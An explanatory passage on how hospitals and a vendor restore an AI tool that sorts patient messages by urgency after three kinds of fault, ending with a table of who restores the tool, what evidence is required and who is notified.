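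In the mildest case, someone in the IT department edits the instructions that tell the model what counts as urgent and accidentally removes heart symptoms. Staff restore the previous day's instructions, the duty manager reruns the morning's messages, and a nurse confirms that the three about chest pain are now near the top. Sorting resumes within the hour, without the vendor's approval. Restoring the instructions doesn't bring up messages that are already buried, so nurses still have to reread the backlog, and the other clinics must hear about the error immediately, before the restart.

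If the vendor's overnight update caused the trouble, the duty manager should ask for last week's version. She can restore that herself after the same check, unless the update closed a security hole. If the vendor offers only a repaired version, its afternoon email is a reason to start testing. The vendor explains what it changed, the group replays a month of messages, and a clinician on call who had no part in the repair reviews the results. The duty manager then turns the sorting on at one clinic, where nurses read every message for the first few days before the other clinics join. The committee hears about this at its next meeting and can change the procedure if it disagrees.

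The third fault is in the model itself. Suppose it ranks messages in Spanish below equally urgent ones in English at every hospital that uses it. A hospital with few Spanish-speaking patients could replay its own messages and find nothing wrong, so local evidence is not enough. The vendor should stop the tool for everyone and decide when to offer it again. Because its own tests missed the fault, it should first test the tool on messages from many hospitals and have someone outside the company check it. If an authority ordered the stop, it must also agree before the tool returns. Each hospital then decides whether to use it. While the full tool is stopped, the vendor could offer it for English messages only, if nurses read all the others first.

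| Fault | Who restores | Evidence | Notified before the restart | Notified afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the hospital's own settings | Duty manager | Exact return to earlier settings; replay of the morning's messages; a nurse's check | All clinics using the settings | Vendor, the same day; committee, at its next meeting |
| Faulty vendor update, earlier version available | Duty manager, with the vendor supplying the version | The version's record; the same replay; a check for lost security fixes | All clinics; vendor | Committee |
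| Faulty vendor update, repaired version only | Duty manager, after the vendor and an on-call clinician approve | Account of the change; replay of a month's messages; one clinic first | All clinics | Committee; vendor, with results from the first clinic |
| Flaw affecting every customer | Vendor makes it available; each hospital's duty manager decides on use; the authority must agree if it ordered the stop | Tests across many hospitals; outside check; each hospital's own replay | All customers; any authority entitled to a report | Each hospital's committee; patients whose care was delayed |
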